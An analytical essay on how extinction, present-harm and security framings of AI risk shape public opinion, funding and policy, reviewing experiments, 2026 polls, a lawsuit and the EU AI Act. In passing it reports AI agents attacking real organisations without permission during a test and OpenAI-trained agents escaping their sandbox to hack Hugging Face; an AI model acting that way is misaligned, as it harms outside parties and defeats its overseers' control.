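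An institution of this kind also affects which evidence exists. In the urn model, funding can make the supply of evidence depend on the framing that already leads. The institute has had years of funding to study control and hacking, and has been told not to study bias, so its findings can be sound and still give ministers a lopsided picture of AI's harms. Still, some of the findings are hard to dismiss as the product of a framing. During a routine test in 2026, AI agents took sustained action, without permission, against real people and organisations outside the test. The institute later traced this to Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had attempted a supply-chain attack, one that reaches its victims through software they rely on.

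The attack on the work and pensions department is more open to interpretation. Chatham House argues that framing influences whether people see an incident as an isolated failure or as part of a larger threat. Nobody had established who was behind the attack, and if criminals had used AI tools, that would be evidence of misuse, a different problem from AI escaping control. Burnham mentioned the attack in the same appearance as self-improving AI. An institute that handles both problems as security makes them easy to link.

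The remedy has changed least. Labour's manifesto had promised binding regulation of the few companies that build the most powerful models, but the government had not introduced a bill by December 2025. Burnham's proposals in November 2026 included a law on the cyber defences of essential services. He also asked AI developers to be transparent and offered to help test their models. Like Sunak, he relied on voluntary testing and an international summit. This could be menu contraction, in which officials improve the existing arrangement instead of reconsidering regulation. It could equally reflect a wish for investment, or caution about confronting American companies and the US president. Stuart Harvey, a software executive quoted by ITPro, suggested making transparency a condition of doing business in Britain, which would not need the companies' consent.

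The compact would need other governments' consent, since the G20 works by agreement among its members. Trump had already dismissed international guardrails in September, when he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

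## Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Critics of extinction warnings have argued for years that talk of human extinction draws attention away from discrimination, surveillance and job loss. British ministers seemed to confirm this in 2025 when they took bias out of the AI Security Institute's remit. The argument had spread in 2023, the year of the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. *Nature* published an editorial that year headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", to which *Big bang, low bar* is partly a reply. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) noted that the opposing camps used different words, with one speaking of safety, another of ethics, and others of security or economics.

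The argument encourages each camp to treat new events as support for its own side. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Los Angeles Times commentary *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) replied that such warnings distract from job losses and the environmental damage done by data centres. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* observed that critics, most of them left-leaning, were dismissing the warning by reflex. According to *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), people on the right spread falsehoods about Coxon's career and called him a Democratic operative. Marcus, a longstanding sceptic of the AI industry, thought that constant talk of doomsday had made AI's real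 harms worse, but he still valued Coxon's account of how people inside the companies think.

### The argument and its defenders

The distraction argument has three premises:

1. Attention is scarce.
2. Extinction warnings take attention that present harms would otherwise receive.
3. Policy follows attention, so present harms get fewer laws, less money and less research.

The clearest account of the scarcity is *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in the magazine *Noema* by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues. They point out that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many risks, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a topic that is already prominent tends to attract more attention, much as in the urn model. Richards and colleagues compare extinction by AI with an asteroid strike,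 a real danger on which societies spend little because it is unlikely. They want some research on extinction risk to continue but object to making that risk a global priority.

They also argue that remedies for extinction risk and present harms can conflict, even if attention to one doesn't reduce attention to the other. Limits on releasing AI models openly might help prevent a system from escaping human control, but they could also make AI harder for outsiders to inspect and help a few companies keep a monopoly.

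O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in the same magazine in December 2025, argues that the distraction is deliberate. In O'Sullivan's account, the heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe to present themselves as the only people who can prevent it, and they turn questions about their own conduct into puzzles about future machines. The Amazon warehouse worker whose movements an algorithm dictates then drops out of the discussion. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) attributes a similar view to Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff, two prominent critics of the technology industry, who say the story of an imminent takeover diverts regulators from the concentration of economic and computing power. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* also says the industry has imposed the extinction story.

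Industry figures have also made the distraction argument, including Nick Clegg, when he was Meta's president of global affairs, and Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere. A vice president at Google co-wrote the 2023 *Noema* essay. Rules meant to prevent extinction would apply mainly to the few companies that build the largest models, while many rules on present harms apply to whoever uses a system. Companies therefore have commercial reasons to favour either framing, and their motives don't show whether the argument is true.

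AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) describes another way extinction warnings might affect policy. Once officials accept that artificial general intelligence is coming, they treat it as a constraint on every other decision, even though building it is itself a decision. This would be menu contraction, a narrowing of the options officials consider, and it could happen even if present harms received as much attention as before.

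In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) looked for this kind of narrowing in three texts, each chosen to represent a camp. The first is *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of extinction. The second is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the investor Marc Andreessen's call to speed up technology. The third is the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded to study AI's effects on marginalised communities. Oldenburg and Papyshev compared the texts' accounts of the future, the social order, the role of science and people's power to change course.

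Oldenburg and Papyshev found that all three texts present the future as largely fixed unless people adopt the writer's own remedy. MIRI wants a global "off switch", Andreessen wants free markets, and DAIR wants communities to take power over research. If such certainty narrows the range of policies considered, the present-harms camp contributes to that too. But one text per camp is a small sample, and the study did not trace the texts' effects. They acknowledge that it is unclear how these ideas reach policymakers, and suggest interviews to find out.

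### Three experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the second premise on individuals. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They balanced the samples by ideology and gender.

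Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group saw only stories about AI as a threat to human existence, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. The control group saw none. The headlines came from real articles, which the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

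Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how extinction headlines changed the ratings. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Change in points | Adjusted p-value |
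|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
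| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction but did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harms. In the third experiment, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally.

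Only the second experiment's fall of 0.42 points favours the distraction argument, and it narrowly missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi ran the third experiment partly to check their earlier findings, and the fall did not reappear. The published p-values imply that the third experiment makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely, and that the two results differ by more than chance would easily explain. The second experiment had British participants and asked each person to rate one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while the third had only American participants and asked about every statement. Either difference might have affected the results. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which is small enough to be due to chance.

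The distraction argument is about priorities, but these ratings don't force people to choose, since a participant can give every danger a nine. The researchers also asked some participants to rank outcomes and to sign a petition for responsible AI, but their verdict on the distraction argument rests on the ratings. The control group is also a problem, because critics fear that a story about extinction will replace one about biased software, and the control group read neither. Comparing it with the extinction group therefore doesn't measure that loss.

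Five headlines also can't stand in for months of coverage. Repeated warnings might tire people of the whole subject or leave them numb to it, and nobody has tested this. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The second premise therefore fails for individuals, as far as anyone has tested it. Reading about extinction does not seem to reduce people's worries about bias or jobs, though their attention may well be scarce.

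### Newspaper space and research money

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, concludes that the experiments weigh against the idea that extinction warnings distract individuals from present harms, but leave open whether they draw institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention away from those harms. Institutions may respond differently because front pages and foundation budgets are more strictly limited than a reader's concern.

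Allaham and colleagues found existential risks in 7.2 per cent of newspaper articles on AI's harms, well below the share that dealt with discrimination (13.0 per cent) or privacy (13.6 per cent). Even if each of these articles had replaced one about a present harm, the loss would have been about one article in fourteen. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 per cent of articles compared with 6.8 per cent) and environmental risks less often (0.7 per cent compared with 2.4 per cent).

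That limit applies only to the survey period, which ended in October 2024, and the survey counted a front-page story the same as a short item inside. According to a complaint in the Los Angeles Times commentary during the Coxon affair, almost every news site and cable show had taken up the extinction story. If so, the share in September 2026 was probably much higher.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues reject most of the distraction argument. They think the release of ChatGPT explains why both investment in AI and extinction warnings grew, so the warnings need not have caused the investment. They also cite a late-2023 comparison of attention and funding, which found that public interest in present harms had mostly held steady or grown after that spring's warnings. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" rose. A statistical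 model linked interest in extinction to somewhat less interest in copyright and somewhat more in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. However, most of the model's estimates were indistinguishable from zero.

Grants also grew. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, more than twice its 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. DAIR received $1.1 million over two years, after an earlier grant of $1 million over three years. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

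People with a stake in the answer produced much of this evidence. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 pause letter, and the person who made the comparison worked in AI governance and was closer to the extinction camp. The larger problem is that coverage of present harms can grow even if extinction warnings draw attention away from them. Suppose newspapers print 100 articles about AI in a month, 40 of them about present harms. After a boom they print 300, with 90 about present harms and 60 about extinction. Coverage of present harms has more than doubled, but its share has fallen from 40 to 30 per cent. We can't work out from either the total or the share whether extinction crowded out present harms, because that depends on what editors would have printed instead of the 60 extinction articles.

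The funding comparison also stopped in 2023, within months of the first big wave of warnings, and foundations can take that long to approve a grant. O'Sullivan argues that money from donors in the effective altruism movement has since drawn young researchers towards extinction risks. The movement tries to do the most good by rational calculation and often gives priority to those risks. A fair test would follow the same funders over several years and check whether they cut funding for work on present harms as they increased it for extinction research. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) used jointly written papers to map how researchers in the two fields collaborate. That method can show how separate the fields are, but not whether one has drawn funding away from the other.

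Ministers kept bias in the British institute's remit in 2023, when they were quoting the extinction statement, and dropped it in 2025, when they were talking about security. The security framing therefore explains the removal better than the extinction framing does. Gebru's criticism now covers the security framing too. In a CNN interview reported in Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, she objected to the focus on geopolitical rivalry as well as on hypothetical machines, and said that both leave discrimination and corporate power in the background.

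### Can one law serve both concerns?

A common reply to the distraction argument is that attention to either concern helps with the other. A voter alarmed about extinction may start asking what else AI companies are doing, and mandatory tests of models can reveal both bias and dangerous capabilities. Swoboda and colleagues offer as evidence President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order, which covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job displacement as well as safety reporting by companies.

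O'Sullivan reads the same order as evidence of distraction, since it mentioned civil rights and labour but put its most forceful duties on the largest models. The disagreement is partly about whether to count the topics the order covers, which favours Swoboda and colleagues, or to compare the strength of its duties, which favours O'Sullivan. Neither approach shows what would have happened without the extinction warnings. The order might have had stronger rules on discrimination, or it might not have been issued at all.

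Showing that the two concerns help each other would require finding a protection against present harm that passed because people worried about extinction supported it. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, believes that the two coalitions have often benefited from each other in this way since the executive order, although they rarely choose to work together. He once accepted the distraction argument and has publicly said he was wrong. His change of position gives his opinion some weight, but he doesn't identify which provisions passed because of the other camp's support. The drafting history of the European Union's AI Act, which also covers both kinds of risk, is a better place to look for such provisions.

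Policies addressing the two concerns can also be lost together. When President Donald Trump revoked the executive order, he ended both its provisions on bias and its reporting duties.

The distraction argument remains most plausible when applied to legislative time. A parliament has a fixed number of sitting days, and a committee that spends a morning on runaway AI can't spend it on software that screens job applicants. While extinction was in the news in 2023, members of the US Congress introduced bills on workers' rights, privacy, deepfakes and election interference, but introducing a bill takes little of the legislature's time. According to MDZ's *El discurso apocalíptico de la IA es una cortina de humo*, Gebru has complained that bills from Senator Bernie Sanders follow companies' technical announcements more and more quickly, and that the haste produces badly drafted laws.

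The third premise, that policy follows attention, is also uncertain here. Schiff could not show it for the ethics framing, which in any case combined safety with bias. A better study would count hearing hours and votes on each kind of harm before and after a surge of extinction warnings, and compare the totals with those from a legislature whose public heard fewer such warnings. Politicians can also be warned against distraction, as when a House of Lords committee, cited in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not draw policymakers away from more immediate problems.

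The distraction argument has thus become part of official thinking, and people still make it despite experiments that count against its simplest version. That isn't enough to call it self-sustaining, because the extinction warnings that prompted it have continued, and some of the people who made it in 2023, including Gebru and Whittaker, were still making it two or three years later. The reflexive reactions to Coxon are better evidence of interpretive feedback, because people used an old argument to judge a new witness before considering what he said.

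## Extinction warnings and American public opinion, 2025 to 2026

Before September 2026, campaigners had good reason to think that warning of extinction was a poor way to rouse the public. Researchers had compared warnings about AI in the United States in October 2025 and in Britain the following March, and warnings of extinction ranked last both times. Then, in a mid-September poll, 63 per cent of Americans said there was at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and nearly half wanted to pause AI development.

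These results conflict less than they seem to, because the message tests measured which warnings would make people act, while the poll measured what people believe. For years, most Americans had agreed when polled that the danger was serious, but they ranked AI well below their other concerns. The events of September clearly changed how much attention they gave it, but it is harder to tell whether their beliefs changed as much.

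### Which warnings make people act

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time. This method, called maximum difference scaling, does not let people give every danger a nine, whereas participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could.

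Jobs and children scored highest, and existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk came last or next to last in most demographic groups, though it reached fourth place among people aged 18 to 24. Each message appeared about 3,500 times across the survey, so the ranking is based on many choices. But each theme had only three one-sentence messages, a small sample of what could be said about it. One message, about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt reality, lowered the average for mental health, and the three extinction messages may also have been weak. The scores are also relative, so a message can come last and still persuade many people.

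The researchers came from the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They take catastrophic risk seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want extinction messages to do poorly. They plan to use concerns about jobs and children to build support for measures such as independent audits, testing before release and liability rules, which would also guard against catastrophe. They admit that such a campaign could get no further than age limits for chatbots.

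The British evidence comes from Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements. In Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*, the group describes a randomised trial with 3,467 participants and 11 arguments, including environmental damage, job losses, surveillance, biased algorithms and extinction. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The scores are relative, so 14 doesn't mean that 14 per cent of readers would act. The trial also measured action, and more than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

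Anger was the emotion most closely associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety. The researchers could assign arguments at random but not emotions, so people already inclined to act may have been more likely to feel angry. An argument about extinction also gives people little specific to be angry at, whereas a data centre has an owner, a planning application and a councillor who can vote against it.

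The two studies' results agree on little except extinction. Jobs did best in America but only moderately well in Britain, although British participants had mentioned jobs unprompted more than any other issue. The environment did best in Britain, but the American study did not test it. Which issue does best evidently depends on the country and on the other issues tested, and it may also depend on what is in the news. Social Change Lab noticed that anger about child safety surged in participants' own comments while Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, was in the news for producing fake nude images.

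Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why the extinction message did poorly. People push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage more readily with dangers that resemble something in their own lives. The researchers suggest that much of the population may be inherently unable to engage with the message. But they borrowed these explanations from other fields and acknowledge that nobody had tested them directly on AI.

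Neither study could measure the effect of the messenger, because participants read short texts that were not attributed to anyone. The studies therefore do not show how people respond when an employee gives up a well-paid job at an AI company to say the same thing.

### An evening at Harvard

A public event in March 2026 came closer to real persuasion. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, using counterarguments gathered from colleagues, and the audience had another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers that 89 people gave to the same survey before and after the event.

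Respondents to the survey estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that nobody outside the companies interfered. The median answer rose from the 40 to 60 per cent band to the 60 to 80 per cent band. This shift makes the change look larger than it was, because the survey offered only seven wide bands. The mean rose by just 6 points, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and most respondents, 54 of the 89, did not change their answer.

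Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. Ten people are too few to establish that experts react differently, but it makes sense that an argument has the most effect on someone hearing it for the first time.

The audience was not typical, since it had chosen to spend an evening on a book with "Everyone Dies" in its title. The comparison leaves out about half of the 180 people who came. There was no control group, and people answered the second survey just after the event, when they may have felt some pressure to agree. The speaker was also one of the two researchers measuring the speech's effect. Kestin and Soares disclose most of these problems. The survey did not measure whether people would take any action,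 and at most it shows that a long, two-sided discussion can raise interested people's estimates for an hour.

One of its questions asked whether participants agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the event 93 per cent agreed, and afterwards 96 per cent did. YouGov had put the same statement to 1,001 American voters in July 2023, and 70 per cent agreed. In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, about 40 per cent did. A campaign group's statement has become a standard survey question, which is one of the ways a framing can stay in circulation. The statement is also easy to agree with because it leaves out how likely extinction is and what anyone would have to give up to prevent it.

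### Two weeks in September

The alarm of September 2026 had built up over the summer. AI agents that OpenAI was training escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reports that after the incident, weekly volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 at PauseAI, an international group that campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI systems.

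Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old junior researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic and accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, supported him and put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent. On 9 September Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that this estimate was "not unreasonable", and Ball recounts that the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god."

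By 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to PJ Media's *Welcome to the Age of Psyops* (2026), he asked the leading companies to slow down voluntarily and the government to impose guardrails and provide legal protections. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed. Bernie Sanders, Barack Obama, Kamala Harris and a number of Republicans publicly supported regulation.

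On 15 September Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, headlined the Pro-Human Assembly, a forum in Washington. Experts, industry insiders and legislators there called for much stronger control of AI, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Politico published its poll the next day. The same week, Trump dismissed the alarm as a "hoax", which the conservative site Townhall praised as leadership. His main argument against slowing down was that China would gain an advantage, so he answered the extinction framing with the race framing.

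### What the 63 per cent means

The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico's poll from 13 to 15 September. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one, a total of 63 per cent. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reports that a further 22 per cent saw a very small risk or none.

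The total depends heavily on people who answered "moderate", and without them it falls to 37 per cent. People also differ in what they mean by the word. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent might reasonably call it moderate, given the stakes, and so might someone who puts it at 40 per cent. The word "terrified" in Landymore's headline is a poor description of the group as a whole.

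On policy, 48 per cent wanted to pause the development of more advanced AI, 31 per cent wanted it to continue and 22 per cent did not know. Trump's voters were almost evenly divided, with 44 per cent for a pause and 40 per cent for continuing, while Harris's voters preferred a pause by 58 per cent to 28. The two groups differed less on the danger, with about 60 per cent of Trump's voters and 70 per cent of Harris's seeing at least a moderate risk. Many people had therefore accepted the problem described by the extinction framing but not the remedy it proposes.

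YouGov had reported a figure of 53 per cent in October 2025. The apparent rise of ten points in eleven months can't establish a trend, because the two firms used different questions, answer options and panels of respondents. It is also small compared with the 26 points that depend on one answer in Politico's poll.

Results from other surveys in the same months varied with the wording of the question. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026, presented in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), 27 per cent said that AI was likely to cause human extinction. In a September poll by the Democratic pollster David Shor, 64 per cent of voters said that AI was very or somewhat likely to pose a threat to humanity's survival. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found 73 per cent concerned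 about such a threat. Opinion may have moved between June and September, but fewer people will say that extinction is likely than that they are concerned about it.

In a YouGov poll of July 2023, 70 per cent endorsed the statement on extinction, which is another reason to doubt that American opinion changed suddenly. Trippenbach and colleagues also note that around 60 per cent of people had said in various polls that they were concerned about losing control of AI. Many people therefore believed in the danger even while extinction ranked last in the message tests.

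### Belief, priority and action

The polls of 2026 are easier to understand when grouped by whether they measure belief in a danger, how urgent people think it is, or what they do about it. People who believe in a danger may not think it urgent, and those who do may not act on it.

| | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Jain, May–June | 27% think extinction from AI is likely |
| | Politico, September | 63% see at least a moderate risk; 37% see a significant or greater one |
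| | Quinnipiac University, September | 73% are concerned about a threat to human survival |
| Priority | Jain, May–June | 6% put AI among their two most important issues |
| | Shor, September | AI ranks 22nd of 39 issues |
| Action | PauseAI, September | 681 volunteers signed up in the week of Coxon's warning |

In Jain's poll, a quarter of all voters thought AI would probably end humanity but did not put it among their top two issues. They made up more than nine in ten of the people who expected extinction. The title of Jain's piece overstates this finding by saying they "don't care". A voter who can't pay the rent may care a great deal about extinction and still list housing and prices first. Some people may also have given a dramatic answer without holding a settled view, which would explain why the answer had so little effect on their priorities.

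Shor's figures are the best evidence of change because they update an earlier series. The importance voters gave to AI rose as much in one week of September as in the whole year before. Zvi Mowshowitz reports this jump in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* and notes that AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. Mowshowitz thinks the danger is real but accepts that its political weight remained low.

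Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covered an Associated Press and NORC poll on AI policy priorities on 8 October. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said so of competing with China. Many people evidently worry about both losing control of AI and losing jobs, so one concern need not displace the other. Quinnipiac University found Americans much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity.

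Activism grew quickly from a very low base. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reported about 300 people at the peak of a London protest in February 2026, up from a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer. In the week of Coxon's warning, 681 volunteers joined PauseAI, nearly seven times the weekly number after the Hugging Face incident and almost fourteen times the weekly number before that incident. But PauseAI belongs to an international movement with groups in 17 countries, so the figure provides little evidence about Americans in particular, and signing up takes little commitment. Opposition to local data centres drew far more people.

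Politicians reacted faster than voters. Soares told *Intelligencer* that he used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. In September he went to Washington to see one member of Congress, and at least five others came by to ask how much time was left and what they should do. If members of Congress respond to an issue before most voters rank it highly, a framing can reach the regulatory agenda without the public support that the message tests tried to measure.

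### Evidence, industry scare or panic?

In Mowshowitz's view, the public and politicians were responding to evidence in September, when they finally listened to repeated warnings from people with inside knowledge after an alarming incident. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defends the sincerity of the warnings. It points out that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside, that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before he had a company to promote, and that several critics gave up large sums to speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, refused in 2024 to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, which could have cost him 2 million dollars in shares.

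The essay also cites a survey in which more than half of 1,580 AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or a similar outcome. Experts' answers depend on wording too, and on the question that Kestin and Soares adapted for Harvard, the median answer from AI researchers in 2023 was 5 per cent. Both numbers are high for the end of humanity, and neither comes mainly from people selling AI. But both were at least two years old by September 2026, so they can't explain why the public reacted then.

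Ball thinks the industry created the scare by setting the terms of the debate. In Ball's view, technology companies have spent years presenting their founders as geniuses whose work outsiders can't judge, so journalists asked Coxon and Hubinger how likely extinction was but seldom asked how they could know. In the American press, The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* repeats the distraction argument and adds that talk of apocalypse attracts investment. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* argues that the warnings make AI seem inevitable, so people discuss how to build it and stop asking whether to.

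Conservatives also question AI companies' motives. PJ Media suspects the leading companies of wanting a cartel, with rules that shut out competitors and legal protection when customers misuse their products. In Politico's poll, however, only 26 per cent of Americans thought AI leaders were issuing the warnings as a marketing stunt.

Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* gives a different account of the sponsors. It describes rationalists, effective altruists and long-termists as being everywhere among both the people building AI and those sounding the alarm. Rationalists, whose movement overlaps with effective altruism, try to correct errors in human reasoning, and long-termists give special weight to the distant future. On this account, a small community could have spread a sincere belief through both the companies and the campaign groups without any marketing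 plan, and its members would then appear to confirm one another.

This matters for the feedback test because agreement between a company researcher and a campaigner is weaker evidence if both learned the argument in the same circle. Hinton is more independent, and so is the sceptic Gary Marcus. Marcus took Coxon seriously, although Talking Points Memo reports that he thought Coxon exaggerated what AI would do soon.

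The industry's interests can't by themselves explain the timing. Ball notes that Coxon's claims weren't new, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom had published similar warnings in 2014 and Soares and Yudkowsky's book came out in 2025. A message more than a decade old can't alone explain a surge in a single week, so something else must have changed. It may have been the Hugging Face incident, a messenger who had left his job, the endorsement of three chief executives, or a more general unease about AI. These came so close together that nobody can use the polls to separate their effects.

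The third reading, moral panic, comes from Townhall, where the columnist Josh Hammer compares the alarm with the Salem witch trials and the Covid-19 lockdowns. Hammer argues, fairly, that a majority can be wrong and that a leader should say so, and a poll can't show that AI is dangerous. But his evidence for a sudden panic is weak because he compares polls on different subjects. He sets Politico's 63 per cent beside a December 2025 poll in which Americans were divided about data centres, and calls the difference a sea change. He also treats the fear as baseless without discussing any of the incidents or arguments behind it.

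Abrams (2026) raises a more careful concern about alarm in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, written two months before Coxon resigned. In April 2026 a man threw a firebomb at Altman's home in San Francisco. The suspect had told podcast reporters that AI would probably end the human race. Abrams wants industry leaders to be open about risks but to keep to facts. One attack can't show that executives' language causes violence, but it is a reminder that willingness to act should not always be encouraged.

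These readings predict different trends over a longer period. If people are responding to evidence, concern should rise after serious incidents and last between them, including among people who distrust AI companies. If the companies created the scare, it should weaken when they change their message. If it is a panic, it should fade along with the news coverage even if incidents continue. The September and October polls cover too short a time to decide between these readings, and pollsters would have to ask the same question again in a quieter month.

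Reactions to the Hugging Face incident are already one traceable case of interpretive feedback, because what people took the incident to show depended partly on what they had read before. According to Mowshowitz, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* convinced Representative Greg Casar of the danger and prepared him and others to react to the incident and to Coxon. A reader of that book would see agents breaking out of a sandbox as the start of a loss of control, whereas The Contrarian accused OpenAI of turning the same hack into a myth about its own technology.

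### The warnings go to court

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, an American consumer group, and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to the trade publication Claims Journal, the plaintiffs want to block further development of the most advanced models. They are suing under California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

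Warnings like these help a plaintiff show that a danger exists and that the company knew about it and carried on. A company can't easily dismiss as science fiction a risk that its chief executive has described in public. American courts generally let plaintiffs use a defendant's own statements against it, so the non-profits can draw on years of speeches, essays and testimony. Anthropic also made a more formal statement in the autumn, when it told investors that advanced AI could pose "existential risks to humanity", as Formosa Deportiva reports. Companies disclose risks to investors partly to guard against later claims that they hid them, but the same disclosures can help someone who wants to stop the product.

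The argument has obvious difficulties. A company can say that a technology could threaten humanity without admitting that a particular model does. The companies can reply that they gave the warnings to get rules for the whole industry, and that if one developer stopped alone, the others would continue. California also generally requires private plaintiffs in such cases to have lost money or property because of the unfair practice, which is hard to show for a catastrophe that has not happened.

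Whatever the court decides, the suit gives the extinction framing another way to persist. Lawyers on both sides now have to address the warnings, even if they think them absurd, and the court file will preserve them after the executives have changed jobs or views. The suit could also make such warnings rarer, because a company lawyer who has seen an essay quoted in a complaint has good reason to tone down the next one. That would be self-undermining feedback, in which taking the warnings seriously leads some of the framing's best-known sponsors to stop promoting it.

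## The European Union's AI Act: a framing written into law

A statute is harder for AI companies to avoid than the suit against them. A court may throw out the suit, and their executives can word the next warning more carefully. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, sorts AI systems by the risk that their use creates, and everyone who sells AI in the Union has to classify each system. Its drafters mostly focused on the concerns of the present-harms framing, such as discrimination, surveillance and physical injury. But they treated these as possible product faults, and their main remedy was to check the product before sale.

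### A product with a purpose

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021. Its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) states the aim of addressing the risks of "specific uses of AI" and divides those risks into four levels. The examples for the two lower levels are those EUbusiness reported at the time.

| Level of risk | Example | Consequence |
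|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Scoring citizens on their social behaviour | Ban |
| High | Software that sorts job applicants' CVs | Requirements on data, records, human oversight and accuracy, with an assessment before sale |
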